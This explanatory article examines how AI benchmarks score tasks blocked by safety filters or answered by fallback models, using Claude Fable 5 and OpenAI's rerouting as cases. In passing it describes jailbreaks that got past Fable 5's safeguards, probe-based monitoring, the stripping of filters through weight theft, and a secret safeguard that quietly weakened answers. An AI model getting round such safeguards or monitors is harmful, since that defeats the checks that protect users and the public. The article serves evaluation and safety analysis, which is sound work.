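# Refusals and fallback models in AI capability evaluations: should a refused task count as zero?

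## Benchmarks, safety filters and substitute answers: the background

A capability evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model measures how well the model performs a set of tasks, such as answering examination questions, repairing software or operating a computer. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and researchers, buyers and governments use them to compare models. Since mid-2026, developers have released some of the most capable models to the public with broad safety filters, which are separate programs that stop the model from answering on certain subjects, chiefly biology, chemistry and computer security. Ordinary science and programming tests also include questions on these subjects, so a filtered model can leave part of a test unanswered whether or not it could have answered correctly. In some set-ups, a second, weaker model answers the blocked questions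 instead.

The evaluator then has to decide whether to score those questions as zero, leave them out of the calculation, or count the marks given to the substitute answer. An evaluator who has an arrangement with the developer can also run the test with the filters off. The choice can move a model from near the top of a ranking to far down it.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. MedQA, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave 1,273 of these questions to four models. They told each model to end its reply with the letter of its choice, and a program compared that letter with the answer key. The score is the number of correct answers divided by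 the number of tasks. The denominator is usually too obvious to mention; here it is 1,273, the number of questions asked.

Tasks are harder to mark when they aren't multiple choice. Some benchmarks use another language model to grade free-form replies, and a test of practical work may run a script that checks whether the job was done. The marking rule affects the score even when the model answers everything. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a desktop computer. *Made with Fable 5.1*, a model launch page from the US company Anthropic, reports that the model scored 77.9% on this test when partly finished tasks earned partial credit and 41.7% under strict marking.

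Question-and-answer tests usually use one-attempt scoring, in which the evaluator sends each task once and marks the first reply. A refusal uses up the model's only attempt. A second attempt would seldom help, because resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, as Anthropic warns developers in *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its technical documentation.

Every score also carries some sampling error, because the questions are only a sample of those the examiners could have asked. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scored 95.0% on MedQA, and Okonkwo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 93.6% to 96.0%. If a way of counting refusals changes the score by a tenth of a point, the new score still falls within that interval, but a ten-point change puts it outside.

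### Safety filters and fallback models

Evaluators usually write a program that sends each task to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software use another. Each request names a model and contains the task, and the reply comes back in a fixed format that a marking program can read. A refusal from one of Anthropic's filters also comes back in that format, as a normal reply with a label and no error message. A marking script that looks only for the letter of the correct answer will record the refusal as a wrong answer.

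Developers train their models to decline some requests in their own words, and for the riskiest subjects they can add a separate safety filter to a model served through an API. Anthropic calls its filters "classifiers". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller automated AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests or outputs and block the response. The block can come before the model has written anything or partway through its answer. Either way, the refusal originates outside the model, so it is poor evidence of what the model knows.

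Filters of this kind stop many harmless requests, and Anthropic tunes them to do so. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that are blocked a "safety margin". The margin is partly a defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get it past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the filter, so if the margin is wide, what they unlock is still harmless.

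Anthropic says biology needs a particularly wide margin because the same laboratory work can serve medicine or weapons. For example, it notes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic therefore launched Claude Fable 5, the model at the centre of most of the published cases, with almost all biology queries blocked. A filter that broad will also block examination questions about viruses, even though they have known answers and don't help anyone make a weapon.

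When the filter declines a request, the system can pass it to a fallback model to reduce the effect on the user. The fallback is normally less capable, and its answers on the sensitive subject worry the developer less. Anthropic's own applications use it automatically, but evaluators using the API get a refusal and no answer unless they have switched the fallback on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, traces this difference through several independent tests. One setting in the evaluator's program can therefore determine whether a benchmark has unanswered questions.

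### One exam, three scores

Suppose an evaluator gives a filtered model 100 tasks. The filter blocks 20, and the model answers the other 80 and gets 72 right. The evaluator then gives the 20 blocked tasks to a fallback model, which gets 12 right.

The tested model refused 20 of the 100 tasks, so its refusal rate, *r*, is 0.20. It answered 72 of the other 80 correctly, so its accuracy on the tasks it answered, *a*, is 0.90. The fallback model answered 12 of the 20 refused tasks correctly, so its accuracy on those tasks, *b*, is 0.60. The evaluator can combine these three quantities in the following ways.

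| Scoring rule | Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals-as-zero | (1 − *r*)*a* | 0.80 × 0.90 | 72 |
| Answered-only | *a* | 72 ÷ 80 | 90 |
| With-fallback | (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb* | 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.60 | 84 |

All three scores are arithmetically correct and come from one run of one model. An unfiltered model that scored 80 on the same exam would beat the filtered model under the first rule and lose to it under the other two.

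Counting refusals as zero gives a score *ra* lower than the answered-only score, a difference of 18 points in this example. Counting the fallback model's answers adds back *rb*, or 12 points. Both differences are proportional to *r*, so the three scores are equal when there are no refusals.

The with-fallback score differs from the answered-only score by *r*(*b* − *a*), which in this exam is a loss of 6 points. It could also be a gain, because *a* and *b* are measured on different tasks. If the filter blocked 20 easy questions and the fallback model got 19 of them right, the with-fallback score would be 91, one point above the answered-only score, even if the fallback model would score much lower than the main model on any exam that both answered in full.

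It is unknown how many of the 20 blocked tasks the tested model would have got right. With the filters off and its other answers unchanged, it could have scored anywhere from 72 to 92. Using the answered-only score of 90 means guessing that it would have got 18 of the 20 right, the same success rate as on the tasks the filters let through.

### Claude Fable 5 and the filters that followed

Before 2026 hardly anyone had to choose between these rules, because *r* was usually close to zero on ordinary benchmarks. Okonkwo and colleagues measured refusal rates of 0.0 to 0.4% for three other models on medical text benchmarks. Two of those models date from 2026, so the result illustrates the older pattern but does not prove it. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical question-answering, also found explicit refusals uncommon in the older OpenAI models GPT-4o and o4-mini. At a refusal rate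 of 0.4%, the refusals-as-zero and answered-only scores differ by at most 0.4 of a point, well within the sampling error on MedQA.

According to Okonkwo and colleagues, most evaluators marked a refusal as a wrong answer. Evaluators also had little established guidance to follow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still taking comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing until 31 March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

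In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two successors built on the same trained model but with different filters. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Claude Fable 5, the model that made the question of scoring refusals pressing, went to everyone, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train a competitor). Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

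Requests that the filters flagged went to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic estimated that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, evaluated Fable 5 before its launch with the fallback switched on and recorded a fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. The first figure counts sessions and the second counts tasks, but it is unsurprising that graduate-level science exams trigger a biology and chemistry filter more often than everyday use does.

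Evaluators scored refusals differently from the start. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback model's answers and placed Fable 5 first. Vals AI, another testing company, published its results under two rules. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports Vals AI scores of 93.18% with fallback answers counted and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 ranked second under the first rule and 94th under the other.

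By then few people could check these results. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial product.

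The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, DW, 2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a further cybersecurity filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a retrained biology filter that let through everyday health and educational questions, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Requests that the filter still caught now went to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. In terms of the invented exam, *r* had risen for code and then fallen for biology within two months of the launch, and *b* had changed with the new fallback model, while the product kept the same name.

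Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026), again with a less restricted Mythos version for vetted users. Fable 5.1's filters allow it to search for software vulnerabilities but not to write the code that exploits them. Anthropic used two of the rules in the results table on its launch page. Tasks that the filters interrupted scored zero on OSWorld 2.0 for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, and on a test of business workflows for Fable 5. In all other cases, an Opus model completed the interrupted tasks. Anthropic adds that the interruptions probably lowered both models' scores.

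The filters have since spread beyond the Fable line. Anthropic's current documentation lists Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as models whose filters can decline a request. The list does not include Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), that model came out on 9 November alongside Mythos 5.2, which is available only to verified organisations. For most of the listed models, the API can automatically retry a declined request on a fallback model. Haiku 5.5 lacks that option, so an evaluator who wants a substitute's answers has to set up the retry in their own software.

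## Kinds of unanswered task and how to tell them apart

To calculate a refusal rate, an evaluator first has to separate refusals from the other reasons a benchmark question may not get a proper answer from the tested model. The evaluator has to distinguish seven outcomes, including two in which the question is answered but another model wrote the answer or the developer weakened it.

### Seven outcomes

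In a classifier refusal before any output, a safety filter blocks the task before the model writes anything, so the evaluator receives an empty reply. Okonkwo and colleagues found that all of Claude Fable 5's refusals were empty on RareBench, a test in which the model suggests likely diagnoses from a list of a patient's symptoms.

A classifier refusal can also come partway through an answer. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist medical examination questions, the same study found 39 refusals that contained substantial clinical reasoning. Anthropic tells developers to treat such text as incomplete and discard it. In this study, the chosen letter had to be on the last line, so an answer that was cut off will usually contain some reasoning but no letter to mark.

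In a model-written refusal, the model declines in its own words, without a filter being involved. OpenAI, for example, trained its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals and separate classifiers as layers of one safety system, so a single benchmark run can produce refusals of both types. Because a model-written refusal has the same format as any other answer, a person or program has to read the reply to identify it. Okonkwo and colleagues searched each reply for a fixed set of refusal phrases. This method is easy to run and consistent, but it can miss refusals with unusual wording and flag real answers that contain one of the phrases.

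An abstention is also ordinary text, and it can differ from a model-written refusal by a word or two. For example, if a question asks which bacterium is in a microscope image, "I can't help identify this organism" is a refusal, while "I can't identify this organism from the image" is an abstention. The abstention is evidence about capability because it indicates that the model can't answer the question, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could.

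A technical error means the request failed, for instance because the server was overloaded or the evaluator had sent too many requests in a minute. Sending the task again later usually fixes it. A reply can also reach the length limit before giving an answer, or be complete but in a format the marking program can't read. On RareBench, GPT-5 refused none of the 1,122 cases, but Okonkwo and colleagues scored only 1,079 of its replies, so 43 were left out for some reason other than refusal.

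When a fallback model answers a task, the answer may be correct, but the tested model didn't produce it. The evaluator needs to know which model answered, or the fallback model's correct answers will count toward the tested model's score.

In the last outcome, the tested model answers, but the developer has reduced its performance on that request and nothing in the answer shows this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard of this type in June 2026 and dropped the safeguard within days.

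### Reading the API record

Each API reply comes with a record of how it was produced, and most of the seven outcomes show up in it. Anthropic's record is the best documented, and is easiest to read in the order an evaluator's program would check it.

The program first gets an HTTP status, a code that reports whether the request worked. Codes beginning with 4 or 5 indicate an error, such as 429 for too many requests or 500 for a server fault. A classifier refusal has the code 200, which means success, so software that checks only for errors will miss every refusal. The same thing happens when an evaluator submits many requests as a batch and collects the results later, because Anthropic labels a refused item in a batch "succeeded".

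The next thing to check is the `stop_reason` field, which gives the reason the reply ended. `end_turn` means the model finished normally, `max_tokens` means it hit the length limit, and `refusal` means a classifier refusal. This field matters most when a reply is empty, because without it a normal ending looks just like a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens (words or pieces of words) with no content because it treats its turn as finished, particularly after using a tool.

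Anthropic's pages give conflicting accounts of refusals written by the model. *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as standard text responses. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide Anthropic published on launch day, that they too arrive with the stop reason `refusal`. An evaluator can avoid relying on either account by checking both the stop reason and the text.

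According to the page on streaming refusals, a request that fails Anthropic's input or copyright checks gets a 400 error, so the error code makes a few policy decisions look like technical faults.

A refusal also comes with a `category` field that names the policy area. The current categories are `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` for help with developing competing AI models, `reasoning_extraction` for attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and `general_harms` for the rest of the usage policy. The field can stay empty permanently if a refusal fits none of these areas.

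Evaluators can trigger a `reasoning_extraction` refusal with their own instructions. Many tests ask a model to think in a marked scratchpad before it answers, and Anthropic lists such prompts as a common cause. The refusal is then unrelated to the subject of the question. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and advises rewording the prompt.

If the evaluator has switched on a fallback, three more items show what happened:

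1. The `model` field names the model that produced the returned message. On a fallback answer to a request for Fable 5, it might contain Claude Opus 4.8.
2. A `fallback` block in the reply marks the point at which one model's output gives way to another's. It names both models and the category of the refusal that caused the switch.
3. A list called `usage.iterations` has an entry for every attempt. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5 took in 535 tokens and produced none, and then Opus 4.8 took in 412 and produced 264. The entry for Opus 4.8 has the type `fallback_message`.

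The list of attempts is the most reliable of these. The `fallback` block is missing when Anthropic sends later turns of a conversation straight to the fallback model, because no model declined them. The `model` field can mislead when the API streams an answer, sending it in pieces while the model writes. The stream names the requested model at the start, but if the filter blocks the answer partway, the fallback model continues from the partial text. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again from the question, so the whole answer comes from the fallback model rather than from both.

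Switching on a fallback also doesn't guarantee an answer. The fallback model may decline too, and if it is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal. A large benchmark run could therefore record refusals because it sent too many requests at once.

| Outcome | HTTP status | `stop_reason` | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier refusal before any output | 200 | `refusal` | No text |
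| Classifier refusal partway through | 200 | `refusal` | Unfinished text |
| Model-written refusal | 200 | Usually `end_turn` | Text that declines the task |
| Abstention | 200 | `end_turn` | Text that admits not knowing |
| Technical error | 4xx or 5xx | None | An error message |
| Answer by a fallback model | 200 | Usually `end_turn` | A `fallback_message` entry in the list of attempts |
| Answer weakened without notice | 200 | `end_turn` | Nothing |

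The record also affects whether an evaluator counts refused requests or refused tasks. A refused request stays in the conversation history until the developer removes it, and while it is there, the same model will usually refuse the next message too. Some tests also use several copies of a model working together, and the filter can block each copy separately. One difficult task may then produce five refused requests, so dividing refused requests by all requests gives a different *r* from dividing refused tasks by all tasks.

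### Why the medical study found no fallback

Anthropic's apps switch to a fallback model automatically, while API users have to request one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, adds that the apps show users which model answered and that the API gives a reason for the block.

API users also have to request the fallback in every call. Bricken and colleagues warned on launch day that no setting turns it on for a whole account or session. A program that retries failed calls or starts helper models can easily leave it out of some calls.

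Okonkwo and colleagues encountered this difference without recognising it. They had read in Anthropic's launch material that flagged queries go to Opus 4.8, so they expected the `model` field to show Opus 4.8 on refused questions. They checked all 1,945 refusals across their benchmarks, and the field showed Fable 5 every time. They concluded that refusals do not route to a fallback model.

The observation is sound, but a simpler explanation is that not requesting a fallback would produce exactly this record. The researchers used the API, and their description of the requests mentions no fallback setting. If they had requested one, Opus 4.8 would probably have answered many of the 1,945 questions, and the field would show a different name for those answers.

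The study's logs are more informative about when the filter acts. Of the 305 refusals on MedXpertQA, 266 were empty and 39 contained text. A filter that blocked every flagged question before it reached the model could not have produced those 39. A few of the 39 may be complete answers that the study counted as refusals because they happened to match its list of refusal phrases. But Anthropic's documentation independently confirms that a block can come in the middle of an answer.

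In the cases with partial answers, Fable 5 had started to work through the question when its response was blocked, so the study's description of the model as unwilling to engage is a poor explanation for them.

Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell what caused the refusals. The refused questions covered ordinary anatomy, physiology and inherited diseases, which didn't resemble the dangerous research that Anthropic had given as an example. The researchers wrote that either the biology filter was blocking questions far outside its stated scope or an undocumented safeguard was at work. The filter is the more likely cause, since it blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and Bricken and colleagues listed molecular mechanisms among its triggers. The `category` field might have identified the cause, but Okonkwo and colleagues don't list it among the items they logged.

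### Refusals recorded as successes

*Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (Caura.ai, 2026) shows how a refusal can disappear entirely from an evaluator's results. Caura.ai runs PeerRank, a test in which models write questions, answer them and grade each other. In a run at the start of July 2026, its software reported that all 110 of Fable 5's calls had succeeded, but it had discarded the stop reasons, which would have identified any refusals.

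The company sent the refused questions again and kept the full record this time. Four calls returned the stop reason `refusal`, each with three output tokens and no words. The questions were about the difference between DNA and RNA, the difference between mitosis and meiosis, how a cell divides, and how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works. For comparison, Fable 5 was also asked for the formula for water and the atomic number of carbon, and it answered both questions.

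The `category` field was empty on the refusals, so even a complete record did not show which filter was responsible. Four questions are too few to estimate a refusal rate, and Caura.ai promotes its own approach to AI governance in the same article. But the accounting error is easy to check and follows from the success code that Anthropic attaches to refusals.

For its next run, Caura.ai added a column for blank replies, which showed six for Fable 5 and three for a DeepSeek model. The company hadn't yet checked the stop reasons, so the six may not all be refusals. The new column didn't change the scoring. The graders still treated blanks as very bad answers, and the software still included those marks in the averages.

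Professional evaluation software can lose refusals in much the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes a general-purpose testing program called Inspect. The *Fallbacks* page of Inspect's documentation explains that the program treats a refusal like any other model output. It relabels the stop reason as `content_filter` and sends the task on for scoring. The task typically gets zero, which the page calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The log still contains the stop reason, but somebody has to look for it.

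Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` option raises an error whenever a reply ends in a refusal, and the error message gives the model and the category. The task is then marked as failed instead of getting a zero. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, so an evaluator who wants a complete run also has to set it to record the failure and continue.

The option also applies to any model that Inspect uses as a grader, unless the evaluator exempts it. Graders can refuse too, because they read the same questions about viruses or software exploits, but a grader's refusal is not evidence about the tested model.

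`fail_on_refusal` can miss refusals. Inspect can run agents built with other software, some of which catches every error and continues, and this can hide the refusal. Inspect can also let an agent retry refused requests, so that the task fails only after several refusals in a row. Two evaluators using Inspect with different retry settings could therefore report different refusal rates for the same model.

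Inspect can also request fallback answers. The evaluator names up to three substitute models, and the log records the model requested, the model that answered and the number of switches. Inspect totals the switches for each task, so an evaluator can filter the results for tasks that used a substitute. Inspect supports fallback only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and in batches, it ignores the setting and issues a warning. An evaluator who misses the warning will wrongly think the fallback was on.

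Anthropic's current documentation shows the category of the original refusal inside the `fallback` block, although AISI writes that a fallback answer doesn't include it. The example in the June launch guide lacks the category, so Anthropic has probably added it since. An evaluator can use the category to count how many fallback answers the biology filter triggered and how many the cybersecurity filter did.

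### The safeguard that users could not see

All of these methods depend on the developer disclosing that it has intervened. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it chose not to disclose its interventions for one group of requests, those about developing frontier (the most advanced) language models, including work on training pipelines and AI chip design. Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards, and its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

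Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the passage from the original system card. According to the passage, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests, with no sign visible to the user, rather than have it refuse them or pass them to another model. For example, Anthropic could modify the prompt, so that the model received different instructions from the ones the user wrote. It could also apply steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which is extra training that changes only a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

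The Fortune article *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) confused this with an ordinary fallback, reporting that Fable 5 would silently default to a less capable model. The passage Willison quoted rules that out. The difference matters for evaluation because a switch to another model can leave that model's name in the record, while a weakened Fable 5 still has the same name.

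A weakened answer counts as an answered task, so it lowers the accuracy *a* but leaves the refusal rate *r* unchanged. Suppose a benchmark on training language models has 100 tasks and the safeguard spoils ten answers that would have been correct. The evaluator records no refusals, and the refusals-as-zero and answered-only scores are both ten points too low. No scoring rule can correct for this, because the evaluator doesn't know which ten tasks were affected. The safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so most tests would never have triggered it, but a test of AI engineering could have triggered it repeatedly.

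Researchers protested as soon as they noticed the passage. Some objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it.

Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible on 10 June, the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, and the `frontier_llm` category now marks these refusals, but the restriction itself remained. Willison (2026) welcomed the change in a post the same day but wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

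Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also reproduced, was that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording blocked requests until one gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. On that argument, a visible safeguard lets evaluators count refusals but produces more unnecessary ones. This drawback seems to have been modest here. By September 2026, Anthropic listed `frontier_llm` among the categories in which it measured low volumes of false positives.

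### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI also sends some flagged requests to weaker models. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity in Codex, the company's programming tool, and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that it would sometimes reroute legitimate work.

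OpenAI disclosed the switch, but at first some users had to look for it in the API request logs, which showed the name of the model that answered. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised one for the other versions within days. By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described notices in both the command-line program and the app.

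Vaughan also reported that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests until the user resolved the flags or the restriction lapsed. In an evaluation, a set of computer security tasks early in a run could trigger the restriction, and GPT-5.2 would then answer every later task, including ordinary programming. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

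For later models, OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the user. With certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may tell the user that a request needs additional safety checks and offer to retry it on a faster, possibly less capable model. For GPT-6 Astra, Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT and Codex ask the user to review a flagged action before continuing, while a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt work unrelated to security.

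OpenAI's API reports cybersecurity blocks differently from Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity passes a threshold, the company can suspend a user's or a whole organisation's access to the model, and requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. If OpenAI does not retain an organisation's data, a single suspicious request can also cause the error, sometimes partway through a streamed answer.

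An evaluator comparing the two companies' models could therefore easily treat them unequally. Many testing programs set errors aside and score everything else, so they would leave out OpenAI's blocked tasks and give Anthropic's a zero, although a safety measure stopped the model in both cases. To count them alike, the evaluator would have to look for `cyber_policy` among the errors and `refusal` among the successful responses. Automatic retries are also risky, because resending a flagged request to OpenAI could add to the activity that leads to a suspension.

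## What a model can do and what its users can reach

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same trained model with different filters. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5, tested without filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives two Vals AI scores for Fable 5: 93.18% with fallback answers counted and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The gap of about a point between the two high scores means little, because Anthropic and Vals AI ran their tests separately. The drop of almost 40 points comes from the filters. All three scores can be correct because they measure different things.

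### Three things a score can describe

The 94.1% score describes the underlying model. People who assess dangers need it to know what the model could do if nothing stopped it. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the company tests each new model's abilities against them. Researchers who track AI progress also need the score. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, a chart of filtered scores could have shown a sudden improvement in biology, even though the company had changed only the filter and the fallback model.

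The 55.56% figure is for the released model with its filters on and no fallback model. This set-up is the right one for measuring how much harmless work the filters block or whether they stop harmful work. Anthropic used it for a chart of cybersecurity tests in its launch announcement. Fable 5 blocked flagged requests instead of passing them on, and it made no progress on the tasks. If Opus 4.8 had taken over, its work would have hidden the filter's effect.

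The 93.18% describes the service, which matters most to people who buy the model or build products on it. A score for the underlying model can badly mislead a buyer. Anthropic says that in cybersecurity, the filters trigger so consistently that Fable 5 with fallback performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A security company that chose Fable 5 because of Mythos 5's scores would mostly receive work from the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for security tasks that could serve either attack or defence, with access through a verification programme.

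The released model can also differ between customers. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people could therefore run the same test on a model with the same name and measure different refusal rates.

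### Why a refusal is not a failure

If a developer counts refusals as zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge to be dangerous.

The argument's premise that a correct answer shows ability needs a qualification, because a model can guess or remember an answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because Astra may have seen old flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. This shows that the model can produce a working attack, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar flaw.

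The next premise is that a refusal doesn't show inability. A filter reacts to the subject of a request or an answer, and it doesn't check whether the model knows the material. The effect on what an evaluator should believe can be written as a formula:

odds that the model is able, after a refusal = odds before × P(refusal if able) ÷ P(refusal if unable)

If a filter blocks 95% of virology questions whether or not the model could answer them, a refusal doesn't change the odds that the model could have answered. A filter that monitors the model's work might block capable models more often, because a detailed, correct answer can look more dangerous than a confused one. In that case, a refusal would be slight evidence of ability.

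In Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, a small detector called a probe examines Fable 5's internal activity as it works and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On ExploitBench, Anthropic found that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts after an average of 27 turns, so the model had usually been working on the problem for some time before it was flagged.

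Model-written refusals are harder to interpret, because a model might be more likely to refuse tasks that are difficult for it. But the evaluator still hasn't seen the model try the task and fail.

The last premise is that a refusals-as-zero score, (1 − *r*)*a*, gives a refusal and a wrong answer the same mark. Here *r* is the share of tasks refused and *a* is the accuracy on the rest. If a filter blocks 95% of the tasks and the model gets all the others right, the model scores 5%, although its score without the filter could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

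A low refusals-as-zero score can show that the safeguards stopped the model under the conditions of the test, but it can't support the claim that the model is incapable. A high score can support the claim that the model is capable, because removing the filters would only add to the tasks it gets right, as long as its other answers stay the same.

On ExploitBench, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the available steps towards a working attack, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8. Someone who saw only a filtered version of Mythos 5 that made no progress might wrongly rank it below Opus 4.8, although it is much better at the skill that made Anthropic restrict access to this class of model.

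### When the filter no longer applies

The reason for Fable 5's low score doesn't matter to public safety as long as the filter works and applies to everyone. Under those conditions, an attacker gets no help whether the model is unable to give it or the filter blocks it. But the filter can stop working, or stop applying to some users, in several ways.

The developer can change what users can reach. At launch, Anthropic said it hoped to narrow its filters as soon as possible, and it narrowed the biology filters in August. A statement in June that the model "can't" answer everyday biology questions would have been out of date after that update.

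A user may also get past the filter. Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic considers the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break. In the test where Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattacks, nobody tried to get around the safeguards, so the result provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

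A second group of users may have a version with fewer filters, as Mythos 5 users do. The safety of that arrangement depends on whom Anthropic admits and how well those users protect their accounts, not on Fable 5's refusals.

Theft is the hardest case because the filters are separate programs from the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold everything the model has learned, so a thief who copied only the weights would have the model without its filters. Refusals that the developer trained into the model would be copied too, which is an advantage over filters. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated and well-funded state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it tried hard, for example by stealing the weights. The company doesn't believe that such states are currently making this a priority.

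The developer's own staff and software also use the model, sometimes before any public filter exists. OpenAI says its safety framework requires safeguards on Astra even inside the company, because of the model's cybersecurity skills and its ability to act without supervision. One of OpenAI's concerns is that the model might take a harmful action nobody asked for, which a filter on customers' requests would not address.

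Anyone planning for these situations needs to know what the underlying model can do. A developer that measured only the filtered version would not know how well to guard the weights or how carefully to vet the users of a less restricted version.

### Testing with the filters off

The most direct solution is to switch the filters off for the test. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 for all the cybersecurity capability results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card. It says these results are the most relevant to its risk assessment and also reflect what Mythos 5's cybersecurity users receive. It didn't publish cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because it expected them to nearly match Opus 4.8's.

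Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to do the same. In 2026, UK AISI ran cybersecurity tests on OpenAI models with the company's cyber classifiers disabled. AISI says it disables them to assess a model's maximum capability, and that such choices are common practice in evaluations of the most advanced models. OpenAI gives the same reason, and both note that the public doesn't get the models in this form.

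AISI gave a similar caution about its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute said that such results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model. The simulations also lacked active defenders and other protections that a real network may have. A score obtained without filters can therefore accurately measure the model's ability on the test and still overstate what it would achieve against a real target.

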